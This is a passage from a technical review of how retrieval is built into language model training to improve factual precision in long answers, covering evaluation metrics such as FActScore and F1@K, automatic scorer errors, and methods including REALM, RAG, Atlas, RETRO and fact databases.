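# Training Language Models to Retrieve and Use Evidence While Writing Long Factual Answers

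## What factual precision means and where retrieval can enter training

Large language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far. When they write at length about people, places or events, some of what they write is false. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches passages from a collection such as Wikipedia or the open web, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. This is called open-book answering, as opposed to closed-book answering, where the model has only its weights to rely on.

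A language model can use retrieved passages without special training, because software can paste them in ahead of the question. Researchers have also built retrieval into training, so that a model learns to request passages, write from them or judge whether they support its sentences. Grounded training is any training in which the model sees or requests retrieved passages while it learns to produce text. It takes more work than pasting, and a gain in factual precision has to justify that work. Factual precision is the share of checkable claims in an answer that are true. In practice, this means the share that a trusted source supports, though the source can be wrong.

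### Why low prediction loss does not make sentences true

A language model learns by guessing the next token of existing text. Its prediction loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(next token | all preceding tokens)

A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a very large body of text, and every token counts equally.

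Facts take up few of those tokens. Suppose a fifty-token sentence describes a judge's career, and two of the tokens give the year of his appointment. If training raises the model's probability on each of those two tokens from 0.3 to 0.9, the model has more or less learned the date, and its average loss on the sentence falls by 0.044 nats. If training instead raises the other 48 tokens from 0.50 to 0.53, which requires a slightly better grasp of how biographies are written but no knowledge of the judge, the average loss falls by 0.056 nats. So a model can reach a low loss and still get the year wrong. When it writes the sentence, it has to give some year, even if it assigns every candidate a low probability.

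In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) tested how closely a language model's loss tracks its factuality. They took true sentences from Wikipedia, news articles and expert answers, had OpenAI's InstructGPT write three false near-copies of each, and counted how often a model gave the true version the highest average log-probability per token. In one example, a false copy changes the year a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. Accuracy mostly rose as perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) fell. One exception was OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, which had worse perplexity on Wikipedia than the far smaller GPT-J-6B but picked the true sentence more often. Annotators then judged 1,200 generated completions. When perplexity and benchmark accuracy disagreed, accuracy better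 predicted which model wrote more factual text.

Those models are old, and their scores (58% at best on the Wikipedia set) don't show how current systems would perform. But perplexity is still an average over tokens. This matters for grounded training because, as Muhlgay and colleagues point out, papers on retrieval-augmented models have widely used perplexity as a stand-in for factuality. A lower loss in such a paper is not by itself evidence that the model's answers are more accurate.

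### How a retriever picks passages

The retriever takes a query and returns the best-matching passages from a datastore, the collection it searches. Most retrievers in this literature compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A neural network called an encoder produces the embeddings, and it is trained to give a question and a passage that answers it similar ones. The system embeds every passage in the datastore ahead of time. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, multiplies the query's embedding number by number with each passage's, adds up the products, and ranks the passages by their totals. With toy embeddings of two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.9, 0.4) and 0.62 against one at (0.1, 0.9), so the first passage ranks higher. The language model receives only the few highest-ranked passages, commonly called the top-k.

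Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of such systems, calls these retrievers dense and contrasts them with sparse ones such as BM25, which scores passages on the words they share with the query. The survey also gives the standard formula for what the model does with the result:

P(answer | question) ≈ sum over the top k passages of P(answer | question, passage) × P(passage | question)

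The last factor is the passage's relevance score turned into a probability. The probability of the answer depends on this factor, so training that raises the probability of good answers can adjust the retriever as well as the writer. Some systems train both, while others keep the retriever fixed and rely on the writer to handle bad passages.

A passage can have a high similarity score without being useful. For example, a passage that mentions Mary I of England in every line can rank first for a question about her accession but omit the date. In *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues report that relevance scores correlate only weakly with the quality of the generated text. Their tutorial is based on an AI-assisted reading of some 2,000 papers.

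### FActScore and F1@K

A long answer mixes true and false statements, often within one sentence, so judging the whole answer true or false is of little use. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and report the percentage that a given source supports. In their main experiment, they asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators broke each biography into claims (26 to 41 on average, depending on the system), and other annotators checked the claims against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Precision fell towards the end of the biography in all three systems, which is one reason to be wary of applying results from short answers to long ones.

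The definition of factual precision assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies meet these assumptions better than most subjects do. The definition also excludes prompts the model declines to answer, and ChatGPT declined 14% of the prompts. It does not measure omissions either. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I that has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

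F1@K, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a scorer called SAFE, adds a measure of coverage. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) recounts, they considered it impossible in most cases to list every claim an ideal long answer should contain. They set a number K instead, the number of supported claims a reader would want. If an answer makes T claims and the source supports S of them, then

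- precision P = S / T
- recall R = S / K, capped at 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Take K = 20 and two answers to the same question.

| | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Answer B | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

B contains no errors but scores far below A on F1@K with K set to 20, because it supplies only eight of the twenty wanted facts. FActScore would rank B first. F1@K also ranks B first when K is 9 or lower, but it ranks A first when K is 10 or higher.

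There is no neutral way to set K. *VERISCORE* (Song et al., 2024), which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them against web search results, uses the median number of claims across the answers of all the models under test. Adding a model that makes many claims can therefore lower the other models' scores. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call fixed targets of this sort "inherently brittle" and measure recall against facts extracted from retrieved documents. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) omits recall and reports the number of supported claims alongside precision. This format is probably the easiest to read, provided the share of declined prompts is also reported.

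### What automatic scorers get wrong

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so nearly everyone uses software. Their automatic version retrieves passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. They report an error below 2 points, but only when using the best variant for each system. One variant came within 1.4 points of the human score for InstructGPT and within 0.4 for ChatGPT, but scored Perplexity AI 9.9 points too low. This reduced Perplexity AI's lead over ChatGPT from 13 points under human annotation to 3. Errors like this could distort comparisons of open-book and closed-book systems that rely on automatic scores.

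Newer scorers have the same problem. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and on five versions they had trained for factuality. VeriScore gave full credit to true claims that had nothing to do with the prompt. For every version that wrote at length, filtering out these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops are upper bounds, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals. Checking the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered scores by about twenty points and changed the ranking of the methods. Changing the pool of models, and therefore K, shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 on identical text. Two runs of the claim extractor, the first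 step in scoring, produced the same list for fewer than half of the answers. The choices of evidence, K and judge each changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

Automatic factuality judgments err in both directions. In an audit of 300 claims by two of the paper's authors, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it tends to understate precision. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had researchers check whether cited sources fully supported the claims in generated reports, and the automatic judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of their disagreements. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five factuality metrics on eleven datasets and found that the metrics contradicted one another and were biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that draws on distant parts of a source.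 Long answers that paraphrase and combine several passages are likely to have both features.

When all claims count equally, a fact-checker's average accuracy also overstates how well it judges the claims that answer the reader's question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, labelled 1,913 claims from model answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six language models they tested as fact-checkers did worse on those than on the supplementary claims. The answers to 46% of the questions could also change over time, so a verdict without a date is ambiguous.

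### Three separate choices

Retrieval and fact-checking can enter a system at three points. A developer can give the model retrieved passages during training, and can also give it passages when it answers. If training uses a reward, a score that pushes the model towards some answers and away from others, the developer can include a check of the finished answer's claims against evidence. Each choice is independent of the other two, so there are eight possible combinations.

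| Passages in training | Passages at answer time | Fact-check in reward | What the cell contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Ordinary closed-book model |
| No | Yes | No | Ordinary model with passages pasted in |
| Yes | No | No | Grounded model with retrieval switched off |
| Yes | Yes | No | Grounded model working as designed |
| No | No | Yes | Closed-book model trained against a fact-checker |
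| No | Yes | Yes | The same model with passages pasted in |
| Yes | No | Yes | Grounded, fact-checked model with retrieval switched off |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Grounded, fact-checked model working as designed |

Results from different cells can be subtracted from one another only if the experiment held the base model, the prompts, the scorer and the scorer's evidence constant. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes close. OpenAI gave its models the same public prompts with web browsing on and off, and had o3 list the claims and check them online. Two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims in error. On the FActScore biographies, browsing reduced the error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 itself and from 3.7% to 1.0% for the newer gpt-5-thinking. Each drop is a fair estimate of what browsing did for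 that model in August 2025. The gap between the two models is harder to interpret. OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5 models both to browse well and to make fewer errors from memory, and the charts don't separate the effects of the two.

Numbers from different papers are even harder to compare. Amatya and colleagues report 35% precision for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FActScore biographies, while Jafari and colleagues report 8% for the same model on the same kind of prompt. Both groups extracted claims by VeriScore's method, but one checked them against web search results and the other against retrieved Wikipedia documents, which probably explains much of the difference. If another paper reported 35% after grounded training, that could look like a large improvement over the 8% even if the training had no effect.

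Comparing scores within a single leaderboard can also mislead. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude 4.5 Opus at 30.6% on closed-book questions and 73.2% on questions with a search tool. The 43-point difference doesn't measure the value of search, because the two tests use different questions and the closed-book ones were chosen to be hard for open models.

Researchers disagree about which of these choices is worth the effort. Some give the model retrieved passages from pretraining on, so that it learns to read them while it learns language. Others store facts in a database outside the model so that it doesn't have to memorise them. A less drastic approach takes a finished model and teaches it to critique both the passages and its own sentences, and to issue search calls, which are pieces of generated text that pause the writing and bring in results. Reinforcement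 learning, in which the model makes attempts and a reward favours the better ones, can train searching and writing together. Other researchers reject all of these approaches and argue that a good model needs passages only at answer time. That option requires no extra training, so it is the baseline that training with retrieval has to beat. Still others put the fact-check in the reward, in the hope that a model can learn to write fewer false claims even if it never sees a passage.

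## Retrieval during pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict text from a very large collection. Retrieval is useful at this stage for two main reasons. First, a model that can look facts up while it learns has less need to memorise them, so a small model might perform as well as a larger one. Second, the model has to learn how to use retrieved passages, including when to ignore them. Pretraining gives it billions of tokens of practice, whereas fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on a particular task) may give it only a few thousand examples.

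Memorising facts takes a lot of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared their system with T5, a closed-book model, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers of at most five tokens. T5 answered 27.0% correctly with 223 million parameters and 34.5% with fifty times as many. REALM, with 330 million parameters and a copy of Wikipedia to search, answered 40.4% correctly.

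A datastore is also easier to update than a model's weights. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) asked their system, RAG, who held 82 leadership posts that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. They switched between copies of Wikipedia from the two years without retraining the model. With the copy from the right year, RAG correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the copy from the wrong year, it named 12% and 4%.

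### How REALM learns which passages help

REALM builds on BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Each training example is a sentence x with some words hidden, and the system has to predict the hidden words y. The retriever gives every passage z a relevance score f(x, z) by comparing embeddings, and turns the scores into probabilities p(z | x) that add up to 1. A second network reads the sentence together with a passage and gives the right words a probability p(y | z, x). Nobody labels the useful passages, so REALM averages over them with the formula given earlier, here taken over every passage:

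p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) p(z | x)

Training raises the logarithm of p(y | x). To see what this does to the retriever, write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a change to the retriever's weights raises a quantity fastest. The retriever affects only p(z | x), so

∇ log p(y | x) = [1 / p(y | x)] × Σ p(y | z, x) ∇p(z | x)

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one passage's score takes probability away from the others. For the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities here, this gives

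∇p(z | x) = p(z | x) × [∇f(x, z) − Σ p(z′ | x) ∇f(x, z′)]

where the sum runs over all passages z′. Substituting this into the line before it and collecting the terms for each passage gives

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ r(z) ∇f(x, z), with r(z) = [p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x)

The number r(z) is the retriever's learning signal for a passage. It is positive when the passage makes the right words more probable than the weighted average does, and negative when it makes them less probable. Suppose there are only two passages:

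| | Retriever's probability | Probability of the right words | Product | Signal r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.47 |
| Passage B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.47 |

The products add up to p(y | x) = 0.31. The retriever had ranked A first, but B was far more useful, so training lowers A's score and raises B's. If one step added these signals directly to the scores, the retriever's probabilities would become 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, and the probability of the right words would rise from 0.31 to 0.47.

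Guu and colleagues give the example of a sentence, with the word "Fermat" removed, explaining that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT gave the missing word a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM gave it a probability close to 1 with a passage stating that 257 is a Fermat prime, and 0.129 when averaged over the eight passages it retrieved. The retriever's training signal depends only on how well a passage helps predict the training sentence. If that sentence is false, training will favour a passage that repeats the error.

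Guu and colleagues made three changes to get this to work. Most words hidden at random can be guessed from grammar alone, so they hid names and dates instead, which raised accuracy on their Natural Questions development set from 32.3% to 38.2%. They excluded the passage that the sentence came from, because otherwise the retriever learns to look for exact copies. They also trained the retriever beforehand to match sentences to their source documents, because if it starts out returning irrelevant passages, the reading network learns to ignore passages and the retriever then gets no useful training signal.

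### Refreshing the index

The retriever keeps precomputed passage embeddings in an index, but each training step changes the encoder that produces them, so the index goes out of date. In REALM, a second process replaced the index about every 500 training steps by re-embedding all 13 million Wikipedia passages with a copy of the current weights. Training ran on 64 of Google's TPU chips and re-embedding on another 16.

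When Guu and colleagues refreshed the index thirty times less often, accuracy fell from 38.2% to 28.7%, below the 31.3% they got from the same system without REALM's pretraining. So pretraining with a stale index lowered accuracy. Even the 38.2% may understate what the method can do, because *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes later tuning experiments which found that REALM was not trained enough for fine-tuning.

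### Why long answers weaken the training signal

REALM fills in blanks and extracts short answers. RAG applies the same averaging to BART, which generates whole sentences. BART had already been pretrained, so RAG is strictly fine-tuning with retrieval rather than pretraining. Lewis and colleagues trained BART and the query encoder but kept the passage embeddings fixed, so they did not need to refresh the index.

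Once the output has many tokens, there are two ways to average. RAG-Sequence scores the whole answer against each passage separately and then adds up the results. RAG-Token adds up over passages again at every token:

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ over passages of p(z | x) × Π over tokens of p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Π over tokens of Σ over passages of p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, earlier tokens)

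Suppose an answer states two facts, each found in a different passage, and treat each fact as a single token. The retriever gives each passage a probability of 0.5. With a given passage, the writer gives 0.9 to the fact it contains and 0.1 to the other. RAG-Sequence then gives the full answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.25. RAG-Sequence gives the lower probability because no single passage supports both facts. Most long answers also need more than one passage, since a biography can make dozens of claims and RAG's passages were only 100 words long.

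RAG-Token did better than RAG-Sequence at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which often combine two facts. For "Hemingway", it relied on one passage as it began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and on another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, the choice of passage no longer mattered because BART could complete the title from its parameters. Human judges compared 452 pairs of clues and found RAG-Token's more factual in 42.7% of cases and plain BART's in 7.1%. RAG-Sequence scored higher on questions with full-sentence answers. None of the outputs in either task was longer than a sentence or so.

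Lewis and colleagues had less success with story generation. The retriever "collapsed" and returned the same documents whatever the prompt. The writer learned to ignore them and performed no better than BART. Lewis and colleagues suggest that stories need facts less, or that longer outputs give the retriever a less informative gradient. If output length is the cause, long factual answers would have the same problem.

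Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, ran into a related difficulty. Atlas puts retrieval into pretraining and lets its language model, a version of T5, read 20 passages at once. Because the model combines the passages itself, the retriever needs a separate signal. Izacard and colleagues tried four. One used the attention the model paid to each passage, one used the averaging formula above, and one measured how much worse the prediction became when they removed a passage. They found no consistent winner and settled on the fourth, perplexity distillation, which was relatively stable and cheap. It computes a target probability for each passage,

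target for passage k = p(answer | question, passage k) / Σ p(answer | question, passage i)

and trains the retriever to match it. For the two passages in the REALM example, the targets would be 0.11 and 0.89. But Izacard and colleagues warn that the probability of the output may barely change from one passage to the next, especially when the output is long. A passage that supplies one date affects only a few tokens of a long answer. A temperature setting can exaggerate the differences, but if they are mostly noise, it exaggerates the noise as well.

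### What pretraining with passages added in Atlas

Izacard and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from pretraining. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model 64 training examples per task and varied when it first received passages.

| Version | Natural Questions | Wizard of Wikipedia | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.5 | 14.1 | 59.0 |
| Passages in fine-tuning only | 9.0 | 14.1 | 67.0 |
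| Passages in pretraining, retriever fixed | 39.9 | 14.3 | 72.4 |
| Passages in pretraining, retriever trained by perplexity distillation | 45.0 | 15.0 | 77.0 |

On Natural Questions, passages raised the score by only 2.5 points when the model was pretrained without retrieval, but the score reached 45.0 when pretraining included it. This is strong evidence that a model needs practice with passages. Most of the improvement appeared even with a fixed retriever, and Izacard and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly taught the language model to use and combine passages. Their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% with 64 examples, almost 3 points above PaLM, a closed-book model about fifty times its size.

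The comparison is weaker evidence about models that get plenty of fine-tuning. RAG, which had no retrieval in pretraining, reached 44.5% on the open version of Natural Questions after fine-tuning on about 79,000 examples. Retrieval in pretraining may therefore mostly reduce the amount of task-specific data a model needs. The gain was also less than a point on Wizard of Wikipedia, the closest of the three tasks to long-form writing, where the system writes conversational replies that are scored by word overlap with a human reply. The improvement was larger on FEVER, which only requires the system to classify a claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide.

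Training the retriever added about 30% to the cost of pretraining, because Atlas re-embedded 37 million passages every 1,000 steps. Izacard and colleagues estimate the overhead as

N / (100 × B × K × R)

where N is the number of passages in the index, B the batch size (the number of examples per step), K the number of passages retrieved per example, and R the number of steps between refreshes. The factor of 100 reflects how much smaller the retriever is than the language model, and the extra work of a training step. With B = 64, K = 20 and R = 1,000, the formula gives 0.29. The overhead grows in proportion to N, so re-embedding becomes very expensive when the datastore is as large as a pretraining corpus.

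### How RETRO retrieves from trillions of tokens

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, avoided re-embedding the datastore by never training the retriever. Their model, RETRO, searched 600 billion tokens during training and up to 1.75 trillion in evaluation. The training datastore alone held about 9 billion passages. By Atlas's formula, with the other settings unchanged, re-embedding them would take dozens of times as much computation as training.

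RETRO is an ordinary left-to-right language model with an extra route for retrieved text:

1. The system cuts each training text of 2,048 tokens into 32 chunks of 64 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of BERT embeds each chunk, and a search finds the chunks in the datastore with the closest embeddings, leaving out any from the same document. Since BERT never changes, the developers could find all these neighbours once, before training began.
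3. Each neighbour comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its own document, so the model can see how a similar text continued.
4. A small encoder reads the neighbours. In every third layer or so, the main model attends to the encoder's output, an operation called chunked cross-attention.
5. While the model predicts a chunk, this operation can reach only the neighbours of the previous chunk.

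The last rule prevents the model from seeing the tokens it is being trained to predict. A search based on a chunk uses all 64 of its tokens, so the neighbours it finds could reveal tokens the model hasn't predicted yet. As a result of the rule, the first chunk gets no neighbours. Retrieval also lags behind the text when the model writes. If an answer turns from a judge's education to his appointment, the model may begin the part about the appointment using passages about his education. The system can search more often than every 64 tokens, but each search takes time.

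RETRO predicted text from the Pile, a large and varied collection, about as well as GPT-3 with 25 times fewer parameters. The gain from retrieval held for models from 150 million to 7 billion parameters and was comparable to making the model ten times larger. This is the strongest evidence for retrieval during pretraining, but it concerns prediction loss, not factual precision.

### The objection that RETRO mostly copies

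Web text contains many near-duplicates, such as reprinted news stories, licence notices and reused code. A model with access to a huge datastore can lower its loss by finding and copying a near-duplicate of the text it is predicting. To account for this, Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, and grouped test chunks by the longest run of tokens they shared with their neighbours. RETRO still did better than a model without retrieval on chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens. They concluded that RETRO both copies retrieved text and draws more general knowledge from it.

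Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disputed this by looking at individual tokens. They trained their own RETRO with 425 million parameters and, for each token, recorded the length of the match with a retrieved neighbour that ended at that token. If a neighbour and the test text both contain "Chief Justice in 1985", for example, "1985" completes a match of four words. They compared the loss on each token with retrieval on and off.

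Retrieval lowered the overall loss by 11%, and almost all of the reduction came from tokens that also appeared in a neighbour. On tokens that didn't, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance. When a match reached five tokens, the loss was only 6% of the loss on tokens with no match, so the gain on chunks with little overlap could come entirely from their few shared tokens. The loss fell by 42% on GitHub code but by only 3% on Wikipedia, the source closest to a factual answer. Norlund and colleagues point to a similar finding for kNN-LM, an earlier model that predicts the next token partly by looking up similar contexts in its training data.

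Norlund and colleagues used a small model, with a datastore of 52 billion tokens against RETRO's nearly 2 trillion. They also didn't train a separate model without retrieval for comparison, but removed the cross-attention layers from their retrieval model. This probably matters little, because Borgeaud and colleagues had found that RETRO performs close to an ordinary model when retrieval is switched off. A larger model might make better use of passages it can't copy from, but Norlund and colleagues expected larger models' gains on tokens they can't copy to come mainly from sources other than retrieval.

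Copying doesn't necessarily hurt factual precision. If a passage gives the year of a judge's appointment, the model should copy it. But much of RETRO's advantage in loss may come from text that has a near-copy in the datastore. An original answer to a reader's question usually has no near-copy, so the lower loss is weaker evidence that RETRO would write such answers more accurately. Testing that required evaluating text RETRO generated.

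### RETRO against a matched GPT

In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt RETRO in four sizes, from 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters, and trained a matching GPT model (an ordinary left-to-right model without retrieval) for each. Both models in a pair had the same main architecture, the same 330 billion tokens of training text and the same number of training steps. RETRO's datastore was the training text itself, so it had no extra information to draw on. The retrieval parts made RETRO slightly larger. In the third size, which they tested for factuality, it had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT had 1.3 billion.

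The test used FactualityPrompts, in which a model continues a factual or nonfactual opening and software compares the continuation with Wikipedia. Entity error measures how often the text contains a named entity that the reference source lacks. Entailment is the share of generations that follow from the source, according to a trained classifier. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while top-p sampling picks at random from the most probable tokens, here those that together make up 90% of the probability. RETRO searched only Wikipedia during this test to save time, and it updated its retrieved passages every 64 tokens.

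| Prompts and decoding | Entity error, GPT | Entity error, RETRO | Entailment, GPT | Entailment, RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, greedy | 39.87% | 37.42% | 12.91% | 16.66% |
| Nonfactual, greedy | 45.02% | 42.45% | 8.75% | 10.88% |
| Factual, top-p | 52.42% | 52.14% | 2.93% | 3.11% |
| Nonfactual, top-p | 56.82% | 56.75% | 2.04% | 2.06% |

RETRO did slightly better than GPT in every row. With greedy decoding on factual prompts, entity error fell by 2.45 points and entailment rose by 3.75. With top-p sampling, the gap almost disappeared. Switching plain GPT from top-p to greedy decoding lowered its entity error by 12.55 points, about five times as much as retrieval did. At this size, RETRO's perplexity was 20% lower than GPT's (8.10 against 10.18), but its entity error was only 6% lower, as one would expect if much of the gain in perplexity came from copying.

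The test also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because RETRO had passages both in training and at answer time, while GPT had none at either stage. GPT might have matched or beaten RETRO if the same Wikipedia passages had been pasted into its input, but Wang and colleagues didn't run that comparison on long text. Entity error and entailment also don't measure factual precision as defined earlier, since neither checks every atomic claim.

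On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, RETRO chose the true answer 23.9% of the time and GPT 22.2%. RETRO's text was also less repetitive, and human raters found the two models about equally fluent and coherent. RETRO produced toxic language slightly more often than GPT when it retrieved from its general training text, and slightly less often when it retrieved from Wikipedia. A datastore full of factual errors would presumably also affect what the model writes.

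Wang and colleagues compared RETRO, on shorter tasks, with a GPT that was also given passages. When they put the best-matching passage in front of the input of a GPT that had never trained with passages, accuracy fell to around 24.5%. They suspect that the model gave too much weight to irrelevant text, which supports the view that models need training to use passages well. Fine-tuning provided much of that training. After fine-tuning with passages, the best GPT answered 50.9% of Natural Questions correctly, while RETRO, using only its own encoder and cross-attention, answered 40.9%. RETRO scored higher than GPT, at 54.1%, only when they also put the best passage directly into its input, a variant they call RETRO++.

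On this test, RETRO's special route for passages worked less well than simply pasting them into the input. When both models had the best passage in their input, pretraining with retrieval added about 3 points. On TriviaQA, another set of short questions, RETRO++ led the same comparison by about 6 points (66.7% against 60.9%). When both models had learned to follow instructions but neither had been fine-tuned on the questions, the model pretrained with retrieval led by 1.4 points on Natural Questions.

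### Weighing the extra cost

Pretraining RETRO took 12% to 26% more GPU time than pretraining GPT, depending on model size. Wang and colleagues think the improvements justify the extra time. The case looks weaker for a developer whose main concern is long factual answers. At the model size they tested for factuality, RETRO took 12% more GPU time and lowered entity error by about 2.5 points under greedy decoding and by almost nothing under top-p sampling. The developer would also have to choose a retriever and prepare the neighbours before the most expensive stage of training, then keep a datastore running for as long as the model is in use.

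Other methods get part of the benefit with fewer resources. Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to an already pretrained model with a small amount of further training and still got good performance. In-Context Pretraining keeps the architecture the same and only places related documents next to each other in the training data. We can't infer what any particular developer decided from these alternatives or the figures on resource use, but they are reasons to leave retrieval until later. It is also unclear from the experiments how well the method would work in a very large model. The largest model in Wang and colleagues' matched comparison had 9.5 billion parameters, and its successor, InstructRetro, had 48 billion.

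More recent work has looked at how much of a corpus a model should learn in pretraining and how much it can leave in a datastore. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and gave them passages only at test time, from datastores of varying size. A datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed, though some datastores were twenty times larger.

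These results complicate the idea that retrieval lets a model skip memorising. When the datastore contained text the model had already seen in pretraining, retrieval still delivered 72% to 92% of the gain it gave with unseen text, so the models had evidently not retained everything they had read, or couldn't recall it when needed. Smaller models with less pretraining gained more in the probability they gave to the correct answer, but larger models with more pretraining gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Singh and colleagues tested only multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Their models benefited from retrieved passages without being pretrained with retrieval, but they trained no model that way, so their results don't show how much it would have added.

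## Keeping facts in a database instead of the weights

RETRO gives a model passages but doesn't stop it from memorising what it reads. Some researchers want to pretrain models in a way that prevents them from memorising specific facts. The weights would store language and general knowledge, such as the fact that everyone has a place of birth, and the model would look up specific facts, such as where Napoleon was born.

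### Why rare facts are hard to memorise

The main argument for keeping facts in a database is that models learn rare facts poorly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000.

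The count is crude, because only a third of the 300 documents that Kandpal and colleagues read as a sample contained enough information to answer the question. People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that a model learns a fact because the training data repeats it.

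Accuracy on rare facts improves slowly as models get larger. Extending the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. The exact number is uncertain because the estimate comes from a line fitted to one family of 2022 models, but either figure suggests that scaling is an inefficient way to learn rare facts. Retrieval worked better. Adding three Wikipedia paragraphs to the prompt raised accuracy at every level of rarity, especially on rare facts.

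### Building the database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a pretraining method in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, and called the result a Large Memory Language Model (LMLM). In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, they changed the name to Limited Memory Language Model but kept the abbreviation.

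Each fact in the database is a triple made up of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The developers extracted these from the pretraining text itself:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated 1,000 documents (the appendix counts 2,000 passages), inserting a database lookup in front of each fact.
2. GPT-4o could see each whole passage, so some of its lookups depended on words that came later. A model that writes from left to right can't predict those. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model briefly on the annotations and discarded the 10% of lookups that it found hardest to predict.
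3. They trained a second copy of the Llama model on the remaining annotations and ran it over the full corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The triples it extracted became the database.

The result was 54.6 million triples, with 9.5 million entities and 8.5 million relations. There are almost as many relations as entities, so the annotating model probably gave the same relation many different names. Exact matches between queries and entries would often fail, so the system embeds the query and returns the value from the closest entry, or "unknown" if no entry is close enough.

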